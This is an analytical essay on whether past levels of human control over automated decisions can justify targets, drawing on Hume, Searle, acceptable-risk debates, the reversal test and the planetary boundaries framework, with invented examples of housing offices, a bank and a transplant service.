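In *How Should MDG Success and Failure Be Judged*, Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart (2013) proposed testing instead whether progress sped up after governments adopted the goals, because they regarded the goals as commitments to make a greater effort. By this test, P succeeds because its yearly fall more than doubled, while Q fails because its fall slowed.

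Their test is also unfair to Q, which was already doing very well in the 1990s and had few deaths left to prevent. A country that did very badly in the previous decade could pass even if its progress was still slow. Faster progress also does not prove that the goals caused it. And the test cannot show when a country has done enough, since it compares each country only with its own past.

Easterly's complaint is strongest when the score is used to judge governments. P's health ministry may have achieved more than Q's, and it would be a mistake for a donor to cut its funding for missing the target. But P still loses 120 of every 1,000 children, which is unacceptable however well its ministry has done. A donor deciding where children most need help should compare current death rates, which would put P first.

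### A value, a date and a direction

Calculating the distance to a target requires a value for that target. For the two invented housing offices, the government's target is 80%, measured as the share of decisions that an official could really change. Over five years, that share fell from 95% to 75% in office A and rose from 20% to 40% in office B.

The target also needs a date. If the deadline is five years away, the UN's method puts B on track, because a share that doubled in five years would double again, to 80%. A straight-line projection, which the SDG Index uses, takes B only to 60%, or two thirds of the change it needed. If the deadline is ten years away, the straight line reaches 80%, while the UN's method gives an impossible 160%. An office could therefore be rated on track or behind because of the deadline and projection method chosen, regardless of its work.

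The UN formula gives the wrong result for A if the target's direction isn't stated. At its present rate of decline, A will fall from 95% to about 59% in five years, an expected change of −36 points. The "needed" change from 95% to 80% is −15 points, so $r$ is about 2.4 and A appears to be on track. This happens because the formula treats 80% as a level A has to come down to. The mistake disappears once the government states that 80% is a minimum and that higher is better.

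For many proposed measures of human influence, nobody can yet say whether a higher or lower value is better. The OECD left 23 indicators unscored because they had neither an agreed target value nor a clear better direction. The share of contracts that AI drafts would also have to go unscored, because lawyers at two firms with the same share can keep very different amounts of control.

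## Can past levels of human control show what the level ought to be?

A past level is a convenient target because it comes with a number and people know they can reach it, since they have done so before. The staff of the invented housing office A want their old 95% back, and they can ask for it without working out how much control would be enough. But their argument is incomplete because it doesn't show that 95% was the right level.

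### What Hume's passage forbids

The philosopher David Hume drew attention to this step in 1740, at the end of section 3.1.1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality made observations about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly said what people ought to do. He wrote that an "ought" expresses something new, so an author who introduces one should explain how it follows from the earlier statements.

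For human control, the argument would run:

1. Human control has fallen since 2015.
2. Therefore, human control should return to its 2015 level.

Even if human control has fallen since 2015, it does not follow that it is now too low. The price of solar panels has fallen since 2015, but hardly anyone wants the old price back. The argument needs another premise, such as "human control should never be lower than it was in 2015". That premise would make the argument valid, and people could then debate whether it is true.

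People who welcome automation also rely on an unstated value judgment when they argue that software should decide because it makes fewer mistakes than officials. They assume that accuracy matters more than having a person who can answer for the decision.

Hume's passage rules out less than many philosophers have thought. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, separates the claim that we cannot derive moral conclusions from facts by logic alone from the stronger claim that we cannot do so even with the help of definitions. For example, "Fritz is a bachelor" does not imply "Fritz has no wife" by logic alone, but it does once we add the definition of "bachelor". Pigden argues that Hume made only the weaker claim, which follows from a general rule that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain nothing of substance that was missing from its premises. By the same rule, nobody can derive a conclusion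 about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but facts about hedgehogs are still not a matter of opinion. Hume defined virtue by what people feel when they observe it, so he thought that facts about human feelings settle what is virtuous.

Despite the gap, facts can still help justify a target. If the staff of office A could show that more families have wrongly lost their housing benefit since officials lost control, they would have a strong case. They would still need the premise that wrongly taking away a family's benefit is bad, but few people would dispute it.

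### Was the old level just, safe or agreed?

One argument for returning to the 2015 level is that it was just. If so, something made it just, perhaps that every applicant could get a wrong decision corrected. An inspector can check whether applicants can do so today without looking at the 2015 figure. That figure is at most a clue to the level that justice requires, and it may be misleading, because officials who could change 95% of decisions could have used that power to refuse applicants they disliked. If the only argument for the old level is that it was the old level, we should suspect status quo bias, which philosophers have a reversal test to detect.

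A more cautious argument is that the old level was safe. Environmental scientists make a similar argument about the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which civilisations developed. But a safe record is evidence only that the old level was enough under the old conditions, and a lower level might have been enough too. The old level may not be safe under new conditions, such as when software that only sorted the applications starts deciding them. A safe record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. An office with a 10% chance of a serious failure every year would still have a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one.

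Consent is a third possible basis, since people lived with the level of control they had in 2015 and perhaps agreed to it. But few were ever asked, and those who were could not have compared it with the AI systems of 2026. If living with a level counts as consent, the argument also supports the present level, which people are living with now. Anyone who claims that people agreed to the old level but have merely put up with the new one has to show what was different, such as a public vote on the old one.

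### Levels fixed by a promise

The promise is the most interesting of the possible premises because it seems to close Hume's gap without adding a value judgement. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, begins with the fact that Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." In normal conditions, where both speak English and Jones isn't joking or acting, saying this is making a promise. Making a promise is, by definition, placing oneself under an obligation. So, other things being equal, Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith, and therefore ought to pay him. Searle claims that every premise is either an observable fact or a truth about what words mean.

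The argument applies to law. Suppose several governments sign a treaty to keep the share of asylum refusals decided by a person from falling below its 2015 level. If Searle is right, the fact that they signed it implies that they ought to do so.

According to Pigden, the philosophers Thomson and Thomson objected to the phrase "other things being equal" because nobody can say other things are equal without making the moral judgement that nothing outweighs the promise. Searle's answer was to move the phrase into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement, and Pigden agrees that it is a substantive moral claim.

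Pigden accepts another objection, which he traces to the philosopher R. M. Hare. Promising is an institution with rules, rather like a game, and a person can understand the rules without accepting that anyone ought to follow them. William Godwin, a radical writer of the 1790s, held that we should do what is just whether or not we have promised to, and that a promise to do wrong gives us no reason to do it. His view is unusual, but he understood the word "promise". If someone can understand the word while denying that promises oblige us, the obligation is not part of its meaning.

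Pigden compares Searle's argument to one about a duel. When the Duke of Wellington was prime minister, he challenged the Earl of Winchelsea, who had publicly accused him of deceit and would not apologise. The rules of duelling then required Winchelsea to fight or apologise. An argument just like Searle's would conclude that he really ought to have done one or the other, but many people at the time already thought duelling barbaric. The challenge implies only what Winchelsea ought to have done *according to the rules of duelling*, just as Jones's words imply only what he ought to do according to the rules of promising.

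Searle replied to such objections by arguing that nobody can have an obligation they have not in some way accepted, and Winchelsea had not accepted his. Pigden answers that people have often recognised obligations they never agreed to, such as those of a subject to a king or a child to a parent. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, maintain that Searle's position was not the disaster some critics describe. Still, the duel is a difficult objection to answer, because it has the same structure as the promise and leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone now accepts.

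Whether the treaty can show what the level ought to be depends largely on who is asking. Searle distinguishes questions asked within an institution from questions about whether to have it. An official who wonders whether her department may let software refuse more applicants is asking within the treaty and can find the answer in its text, but a parliament deciding whether to renew the treaty can't settle the matter by pointing out that it signed the last one.

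The level's authority does not come from the past in either case. If the governments had promised to reach 80%, a level none of them had ever achieved, the treaty would have bound them just as much.

### The precedent of acceptable risk

Engineers and psychologists had a similar debate about technological risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk of death society should accept from a new technology, and looked for the answer in the risks society already accepted. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, driving and hunting with estimates of their monetary benefits. People seemed willing to accept risks about a thousand times greater when they chose them, as skiers do, than when they had no choice. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk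 for twice the benefit.

Starr assumed that society had reached a reasonable balance between risks and benefits through long trial and error. This assumption let him infer what the balance ought to be from what it was. He acknowledged that his method could not distinguish what is best for society from what is traditionally acceptable.

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave the name "bootstrapping" to methods that derive future standards from the levels of risk people have tolerated in the past. They saw some merit in this approach, because a balance that emerged over decades may reflect concerns that an analyst working for a few months would miss. But people may have tolerated a risk because they did not know about it or had no alternative, and an average does not show whether those who bore the risk also received the benefit. Bootstrapping carries any such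 faults into the new standard.

Five years ago, officials in the invented office B could change only 20% of the software's decisions, and nobody protested. A bootstrapper would conclude that 20% was acceptable and that the office, now at 40%, has more human control than it needs. But the applicants may not have known that software was deciding their cases, and they had no other office to apply to.

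Trial and error is also a weaker reason to trust past levels of control than to trust past levels of risk. When a type of aircraft keeps crashing, newspapers report the deaths and the public demands changes. But if software wrongly refuses an applicant and no official has time to reopen the case, the applicant may never learn of the mistake, so there is less pressure to change how much control officials have.

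Even a level of human control that was right when it was set can become wrong later. A bank that had people check every loan in 2015 was weighing the cost of their time against the mistakes they caught. The best level of checking may now be lower if the bank's loan software makes half as many mistakes, or higher if the software makes decisions the bank's directors used to make.

### Were the old institutions any good?

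The gradual disempowerment argument also starts from the claim that society worked fairly well before AI. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies, cultures and states "fairly aligned" with what people want. If they are wrong, returning to earlier levels of human influence would restore a society that never served people very well.

The best-known evidence against it is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. They estimated support for each change among people with a median income, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile of income, who represented the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

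The coefficients below, which Bashir reprints in his critique of the study, measure how strongly each group's preferences predicted the outcome.

| Group | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elite | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get the policies they want, but only because the elite wants them too. The support of average citizens seems to matter a good deal when analyzed on its own, but their influence almost disappears once the analysis accounts for how often they want the same things as richer people.

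Bashir (2015) argues that the method could not support such a strong conclusion. The preferences of the two income groups had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, so there was little disagreement from which to work out whose preferences mattered. He tested the method on artificial data in which he set the true coefficient for average citizens' influence at about 0.4, more than half that of the elite. The method still reported practically no influence in more than 20% of trials. He calculates that the published result would be only about 2.5 times as likely if the true coefficient were 0.03 (almost no influence) as it would be if the coefficient were 0.41 (moderate influence).

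Bashir also reanalyzed the original data and found that when average citizens and the elite disagreed, each got their way about equally often. When at least 80% of average citizens wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the elite. But getting one's way does not prove influence. Bashir notes that average citizens more often favored the status quo in these disagreements, and about two thirds of all the proposed changes failed. Average citizens could therefore have gotten their way in many of these disagreements without influencing Congress.

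J. Alexander Branham, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, also challenged the study. He told a conference of opinion researchers that its dramatic claims were probably wrong, according to *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, an article in the American political magazine Reason. Gilens and Page have stood by their findings. The dispute leaves the influence of average citizens uncertain, which makes it hard to use as a baseline. The data don't clearly show whether the coefficient is 0.03 or 0.4, and those values would describe very different democracies.

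The study measured whether citizens influence policy, while "fairly aligned" means that people broadly get what they want. People can get what they want without having any influence, as Gilens and Page say average citizens often do, so the study would not refute Kulveit and colleagues even if it were entirely right. But it would be a serious problem for a target of restoring citizens' past influence, because citizens would have had very little.

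Kulveit and colleagues can also rely on a weaker premise. They acknowledge that human-run societies have revoked rights and committed genocide, but argue that even the worst of these depended on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. One can value this dependence as a safeguard without thinking the past was good. It is a reason not to let human influence fall to nothing, but it does not show whether the level of 2015, or any other year, is the right one.

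### Whose control does the baseline record?

A measure of "human" control may describe the control of only some people. In 1970, Swiss voters had more direct control than citizens of most democracies because they could challenge national laws in referendums. But all of these voters were men, since women could not vote in Swiss national elections until 1971. An indicator of how often voters decided national questions would still have given Switzerland a high score. A campaign to restore the 1970 level of control would have needed to specify whether it meant the use of referendums or the all-male electorate.

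Gilens and Page's results raise the same problem. Suppose they are right, and AI systems gradually take over the influence that rich Americans and their lobbyists have had. Human influence as a whole would collapse, but the average citizen would lose little because she had almost none. She might still be worse off, since the elite at least shared many of her wishes and the AI systems might not. But she would want influence she never had, and a figure for that cannot come from a historical baseline.

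The 95% in office A measures control by its officials, and returning to that level would restore their discretion. An applicant might prefer a right to appeal to an independent tribunal, which would give her some control over her own case. If the office never offered that right, returning to the level of five years ago won't provide it.

### Facts in the target and values in the measurement

A target chosen on principle and a baseline both depend on facts and value judgements. The government's target of 80% for the two offices makes sense only if officials who have the authority, time and information to change a decision do correct mistakes. If a trial showed that they approved everything, the government would have a good reason to revise its target, even if its view of what applicants deserve stayed the same. The target must also be achievable. A rule that an official must study 400 files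 a day would not protect applicants, because officials could not follow it.

The baseline depends on values because someone had to decide what to count as control. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it with data, but first they have to decide whether well-being means pleasure, satisfaction with one's life or something else, and that decision depends partly on what they think makes a life go well.

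"Human control has fallen since 2015" also combines a factual claim with a value judgment. Oberman could agree with Sharma and colleagues on everything a driver who depends on directions can and cannot do, yet disagree about whether being able to manage alone is part of the control worth having.

The definition of control can determine whether an auditor finds a decline. Suppose that officials in office A still have formal authority over 95% of decisions, and that measured control fell from 95% to 75% only because they now have less time for each case. An auditor who counted only authority would report 95% in both years. The auditor who includes time does so because she thinks authority is not worth much to an applicant if officials have no time to use it. That is a reasonable judgement about what matters, but she made it before she collected any data.

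Alexandrova accepts mixed claims, because a science of well-being without them would have little to do with well-being. She recommends that researchers state their value judgements openly, check whether these are controversial, and discuss them with the people the research affects. In office A, the auditor could publish separate figures for authority and time. Staff asking for "95%" would then have to say which of the two they want back, and why.

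## Is attachment to past levels of control a status quo bias?

The staff of the hypothetical housing office A may want their old 95% back because it protected applicants, or only because they were used to it. The second motive is status quo bias, a preference for a state of affairs only because it is or was the existing one. The staff may not know which motive they have. People in experiments on this bias readily accept that others show it but tend to doubt that they show it themselves.

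### How an old figure affects a new decision

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments. Some students read only this, while others also read that much of the money was already in one of the four investments and could be moved at almost no cost. When none of the money was already invested, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the money was already in those bonds and fell to 21% when it was in something else.

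The groups were small, and the 47% comes from a group of only 19 students, but the pattern was common. Of the 66 options that Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested in this way, 46 were most popular as the status quo and least popular when another option was the status quo. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues later repeated four of the questions with Americans recruited online and reported strong support for the bias in three, including the one about investments.

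Another of the original questions is closer to the problem of human control because it involved a quantity and a figure from the past. The students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all had the same information about demand but read different figures for what the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. Those who read 100,000 acre-feet gave the town 153,000 on average, while those who read 300,000 gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 in the past figure therefore changed the average allocation by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect was a mistake. Part of it may have been sensible, since the previous commissioner could have known something about the town that the students did not.

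### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to tell when such a preference is suspect and applied it to genetic enhancement. Many people believe that making everyone more intelligent would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether making everyone slightly less intelligent would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

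The test applies to a continuous parameter, a quantity that can change by small amounts. If we graph the goodness of the consequences against intelligence as a hilly line, the local optima are the hilltops. Nearly every other point is on a slope, where a small step one way leads up. It would be a coincidence if society were already at a hilltop, so Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof on people who oppose small steps in both directions. If those people can't explain why neither step would be an improvement, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The result is less clear for large changes, because a wide stretch of the line is more likely to include a hilltop.

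Someone who objects to a change but would welcome the opposite change does not need to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord's example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects that genetic enhancement would give parents more influence over what their children are like. Sandel seems to think parents already have too much influence, so he is not claiming that the present amount is ideal.

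People who oppose both changes may still have good reasons, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four. The first is evolutionary adaptation. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed worse proportions. This reason fails if conditions have changed, as they have for our taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce. The second is transition costs. The metric system is better than American units, but the burden of switching might outweigh the benefits. The third is risk, which can justify leaving things alone only if the expected losses from a change are larger than the expected gains. The fourth comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On that view, we may have no reason to create more intelligent people, or to change existing people so radically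 that they become someone else.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, begins with a disaster. A chemical that nobody can remove has entered the water supply, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, so people should surely take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this. If the higher level is better, it would also have been good to take the therapy if there had never been a chemical.

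The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. When the chemical disappears, people can't keep both, because the level will rise unless they intervene. Bostrom and Ord argue that this version already accounts for the four reasons, since anyone who decides against poisoning the water has weighed the costs and risks of the higher level.

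### A bank and a transplant service

Applying Bostrom and Ord's test to human control of machines goes beyond their paper, which does not discuss that subject. The parameter could be the share of consequential decisions that people can overturn. Someone who thinks that having less control than in 2015 is bad should then ask whether having more would be good.

Suppose that staff at a bank could overturn 60% of its loan software's refusals in 2015 and can overturn 45% now. In 2015, the other 40% were final because the software did not record its reasons for them, so staff could not tell which were mistakes. More control would probably have been better. If the software wrongly refuses 100 customers a month, and mistakes are equally common among all refusals, staff could correct at most 60 of these mistakes in 2015 and can correct at most 45 now. Returning to the old level would help up to 15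 more customers a month but leave 40 with no remedy. People who object to the fall are not biased, because they can point to the customers it harms. But the same reason implies that 60% was too low. Nobody had chosen that figure, which was the share of refusals for which the old software recorded its reasons.

The double reversal test gives the same answer. If a wave of retirements in 2015 had threatened to cut the share from 60% to 45%, the bank could have kept it at 60% by buying a tool that reconstructed the software's reasons. Once it had replaced the retired staff, the share would have risen to 75%. Hardly anyone would have switched off the tool to get back to 60%, which suggests that the tool would have been worth having even without the retirements.

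The weakness in this argument is that the bank has already paid for the tool by the time the new staff arrive, so keeping it may be sensible even if buying it just to get from 60% to 75% would not have been. This is easy to miss in the story of the poisoned water, where the therapy is cheap.

More control can also be worse. Suppose a transplant service ranks patients by published medical rules, and that in 2015 its doctors could overturn the ranking in the 10% of cases where a patient's record contained an error. If they could overturn fewer rankings, some errors would go uncorrected, and if they could overturn more, patients with money or friends at the hospital might move up the list. The service opposes both changes and can explain why, so it meets the burden of proof.

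However, its explanation does not depend on what doctors could do in 2015. If better record-keeping has since reduced errors to 4% of cases, the same reasoning now supports 4%, and anyone who still insisted on 10% would be defending a baseline that is no longer justified.

A national indicator that combined the two institutions would be unsuitable for the test, because a total across very different decisions is not closely tied to how good the consequences are. The overall share could stay the same while the bank's customers lost their remedies and the transplant doctors gained the power to help their friends, even though both changes are for the worse.

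### When people cannot take control back

Three of the four reasons that Bostrom and Ord discuss give little support to the 2015 level. The evolutionary reason is weak because institutions do not evolve by natural selection, and trial and error is a poor substitute when people never learn that software has wronged them. Transition costs support today's level instead, because the bank would have to hire and train people to return to 60%. Person-affecting reasons hardly apply, since letting staff overturn more loan refusals doesn't turn anyone into a different person.

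Risk is more promising, because a fall in human control may be harder to undo than a rise. People who have too much control over a decision can hand it to a machine later, but people who have too little may be unable to take the decision back, for the reasons Boudreaux gave in the RAND interview.

A simple calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose that a change in the level of control is equally likely to make things better or worse by one unit a year, and that people find out which after one year. If they can undo the change, they keep a good result for ten years but put up with a bad one for only a year. The expected result over ten years is

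$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$$

If they can't undo it, a bad result also lasts ten years, and the expected result is

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$$

A reversible experiment with more human control would be well worth trying, but an irreversible experiment with less control would gain nothing on average, and would be a bad idea if harm were even slightly more likely than benefit.

Irreversibility can therefore explain why a fall in control is worse than a rise of the same size, but not why a rise would be bad. In this example, it is a reason to try a rise. A person who wants exactly the 2015 level needs another argument against going higher.

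The risk of irreversible loss is also no reason to prefer the level of control in any particular year. A bank where the share of decisions that people can overturn has fallen from 60% to 45% can recover if it still employs people who understand lending. A bank at 60% may already be unable to recover if its staff only know how to correct the software and could not run the business without it. The ability to take back control is what should be protected, and the share of decisions that people can overturn may be a poor guide to it.

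Keeping or increasing human control can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Customers who have a legal right to human review will resist losing it, so that increase in control may be hard to undo. And if a more accurate system would save patients' lives, the deaths that occur while doctors keep control are irreversible too. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that anyone weighing the risks of a change in intelligence must count the dangers it would reduce as well as those it would create.

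### Is it irrational to prefer what exists?

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Its use for human control is limited partly because people often choose the level of control on purpose. The test relies on the idea that a society is unlikely to reach a local optimum by chance, but the transplant service chose its rule deliberately. A critic would have to examine the reasons for that rule, since the rarity of local optima would be only weak evidence against it.

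*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends status quo bias, arguing that such deep-rooted inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be a reason to take people's unease about automation seriously. But the bias is much older than loan software, so it is unlikely to show whether 60% is a better level of human control than 75%.

A more fundamental objection is that preferring what exists may not be a mistake. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something of greater value could replace them. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for how much value it contains. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten others. Job has reason to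 wish he had kept his first children, however good the later ones are.

Nebel concludes that a status quo bias is sometimes rational. A person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might argue that either change would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. This is a real reason, and it can help her pass the reversal test, although the benefits of higher intelligence might still outweigh it. Cohen thought the test did not apply to his view, because the test concerns only the value of consequences and his principle is about how to treat valuable things. Nebel disagrees, because an outcome may be better partly because people have preserved what they had reason to preserve.

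Cohen's principle gives more support for preserving a practice than for preserving a percentage. Someone might cherish trial by jury and regret its replacement by software, even if the software convicted fewer innocent people. It is hard to imagine anyone cherishing the power to overturn 60% of loan refusals in the same way. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers another explanation for many of Cohen's examples, that a thing's historical significance can make it valuable for its own sake. This explanation would also give more reason to preserve jury trials than to preserve a particular percentage.

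Cohen's principle also concerns things that still exist, while people who campaign for the 2015 level of control usually want to restore something that is gone. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that the government had to move because it stood over a coal deposit. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the residents chose one remarkably like the winding streets of the old town, which had grown up over centuries without a plan. Cohen's principle would have been a reason not to destroy the old town, but it is a much weaker reason to build a copy, because the copy is a different town.

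Nebel warns that people can use conservatism to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway, and that conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice, such as officials' power to refuse applicants they dislike.

Cohen also believed that people must accept some things as given, and Nebel quotes him as calling "the attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant. This might be a reason not to extend human control to every decision, but the bank can't use it to choose a level of control. The reversal test isn't enough either, because it only compares a level with others close to it, and a level that is better than its neighbours may still be much worse than one further away. The test can show the bank that 60% was too low. To choose between 75% and 95%, the bank has to know how many more wrong refusals its staff would correct and what the extra work would cost.

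## When can a past state mark a safe limit?

A past level makes a better limit when evidence shows that exceeding it is dangerous. Environmental scientists have made that case for the whole planet in the planetary boundaries framework. They start from the conditions of the Holocene and look for limits on nine processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, the ozone layer and the water cycle.

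### From the Holocene to a number

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, argue that people have built their whole way of life around the steady climate of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. They therefore treat the Earth's range of variation during that period as a reference point for a desirable state of the planet.

The argument doesn't require the Holocene to be the best possible climate. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (Rockström, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same lead author, calls it the only state of the Earth that we have evidence could support the world as we know it. The argument still needs the value judgement that complex societies should survive, but few people would dispute that. It also has an answer to the reversal test, because a large step back towards the ice age would be harmful too.

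The next step is to choose a control variable for each process, a measurable quantity that tracks its state. For climate change, one is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The scientists then look for a threshold, a point where a small further change sets off a large and abrupt one. Arctic sea ice may have such a threshold. Ice reflects sunlight, so when some of it melts, the darker water underneath absorbs more heat and melts more ice.

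Thresholds exist regardless of what people choose, but nobody knows exactly where they are. Researchers can only estimate a range, which Rockström and colleagues call the zone of uncertainty. They place the boundary at the lower end of this zone, where the danger would begin if the most pessimistic estimates were right. The boundary is therefore a limit that people choose, short of the threshold itself.

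Before industrialisation, the air contained about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. Rockström and colleagues put the zone of uncertainty for dangers such as the loss of polar ice sheets at 350 to 550 ppm, so they set the boundary at 350. In 2025 the concentration was 423 ppm and scientists put the start of high risk at 450, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. That concentration is a little over a third of the way through the original zone, but almost three quarters of the way through if the zone ends at 450 ppm.

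### Counting the crossed boundaries

In 2009, Rockström and colleagues could put numbers on only seven of the nine boundaries. They judged that humanity had crossed three, for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The count had risen to four by 2015, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*, and Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) raised it to six in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*. Ocean acidification became the seventh boundary crossed in 2025. The count is still seven in the newest Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

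Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that all seven transgressed boundaries are getting worse and that four of them, including climate change, are in the high-risk zone. Carbon dioxide alone would not put climate change there, since it is at 423 ppm and high risk starts at 450. But climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity traps. It had reached 2.8 watts per square metre by 2021–2022, above the 1.5 at which the zone of uncertainty ended in the 2009 paper.

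Much of the rise from three crossed boundaries to four, six and then seven comes from changes in measurement. Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, applied recent measures to data going back to 2000. In their figures, the world was already beyond six of the nine boundaries in 2000–2001. The three missing from the 2009 count were chemical pollution, land use and fresh water. Rockström and colleagues had no number for chemical pollution. They measured land use by the area of cropland, while Fanning and Raworth measure the forest that remains. They measured fresh water by how much people consume, while the newer measures track how far rivers and soils depart from their natural state.

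The crossings became deeper over those years, which a count of them cannot show. To know whether things are getting worse, a government needs to measure the distance from each boundary in the same way every year.

### Distance and change side by side

Fanning and Raworth provide those distances. Their "doughnut" is a diagram of two rings, in which the outer ring marks the planetary boundaries and the inner ring marks minimum social standards. The aim is for humanity to live between the two. They calculate overshoot for most of the ecological indicators as

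$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x^{*} - x_{\text{base}}} - 1$$

where $x$ is the present value, $x^{*}$ is the boundary and $x_{\text{base}}$ is the pre-industrial level. The table applies the formula to carbon dioxide.

| | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial level | 280 | −100% |
| Boundary | 350 | 0% |
| 2021–2022 | 416 | 94% |
| 2025 | 423 | 104% |
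| Start of high risk | 450 | 143% |

The formula uses both a historical baseline and a limit, and the baseline strongly affects the score. A concentration of 416 ppm is only 19% higher than the boundary of 350 ppm, but it is almost twice as far from the pre-industrial level as the boundary is.

Fanning and Raworth report each distance along with how fast it is changing and how fast it would have to change. The overshoot for carbon dioxide grew by 3.1 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2022. It would have to shrink by 3.4 points a year to disappear by 2050, which they warn may not be physically possible.

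Ocean acidification shows why it helps to have both figures. In 2021–2022 it was still on the safe side of its boundary, with an overshoot of −6%, so a check of the limit alone would have found no problem. But the overshoot had been −34% in 2000–2001 and was rising by 1.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach the boundary in about five years. The Health Check reported in 2025 that the boundary had been crossed.

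Fanning and Raworth set the standards for the inner ring without using the past. One standard is that no country should lose more than 25 of every 1,000 children before the age of five. The share of the world's people living in countries that fail this standard fell from 75% to 42% in two decades. A limit taken from pre-industrial times would not work here, because far more children died then. For political voice, their indicator is the share of people who live under autocratic governments, which rose from 46% to 71%. Their target is zero, and the world was far from it in both periods. The Holocene can supply a limit for carbon dioxide because its climate was good, but it can't supply one for child survival or political voice, which were both poor then.

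### How much risk, and for whom?

Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are a matter of science, but the position of a boundary depends on how much risk the world is willing to take. If governments had accepted more risk and set the carbon dioxide boundary at 450 ppm, the middle of the original zone, the present level would count as safe, even with the same evidence about ice sheets.

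The later paper makes this choice easier to see because it grades the risk at several levels of global warming. "Significant harm" here means serious losses such as death, displacement, hunger or loss of livelihood.

| Warming since pre-industrial times | Likelihood of passing tipping points | Exposure of people to significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 °C | low | moderate |
| 1.0 to 1.5 °C | moderate | high |
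| 1.5 to 2.0 °C | high | very high |
| above 2.0 °C | very high | very high |

Rockström, Gupta and colleagues put the safe limit at 1.5 °C, where the likelihood of passing tipping points becomes high. They note that the older boundary of 350 ppm corresponds to about 1 °C, where that likelihood is still low. The two papers therefore use "safe" for different amounts of risk.

A limit that keeps the planet stable may still allow harm to many people. At 1.0 °C of warming, tens of millions of people already faced extremes of humid heat. At 1.5 °C, more than 200 million could face average temperatures that no population has lived with before, and more than 500 million could be exposed to long-term sea-level rise. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues therefore add a "just" limit of 1.0 °C, meant to prevent significant harm on this scale. They recommend using whichever limit is stricter. When they wrote,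 warming stood at 1.2 °C, which was within the safe limit but above the just one.

The two limits can also differ because they protect different things. For air pollution, the safe limit protects the monsoon rains, which particles in the air can disrupt. The just limit protects people's lungs and is stricter, and 85% of the world's population breathes air that exceeds it.

The boundaries are still not arbitrary. Someone who rejects the 1.0 °C limit has to argue either that the estimates of harm are wrong or that this much harm is acceptable. But we cannot determine how much harm is acceptable from Holocene conditions, and critics also question whether scientists have any special authority to decide it.

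### Limits without a known threshold

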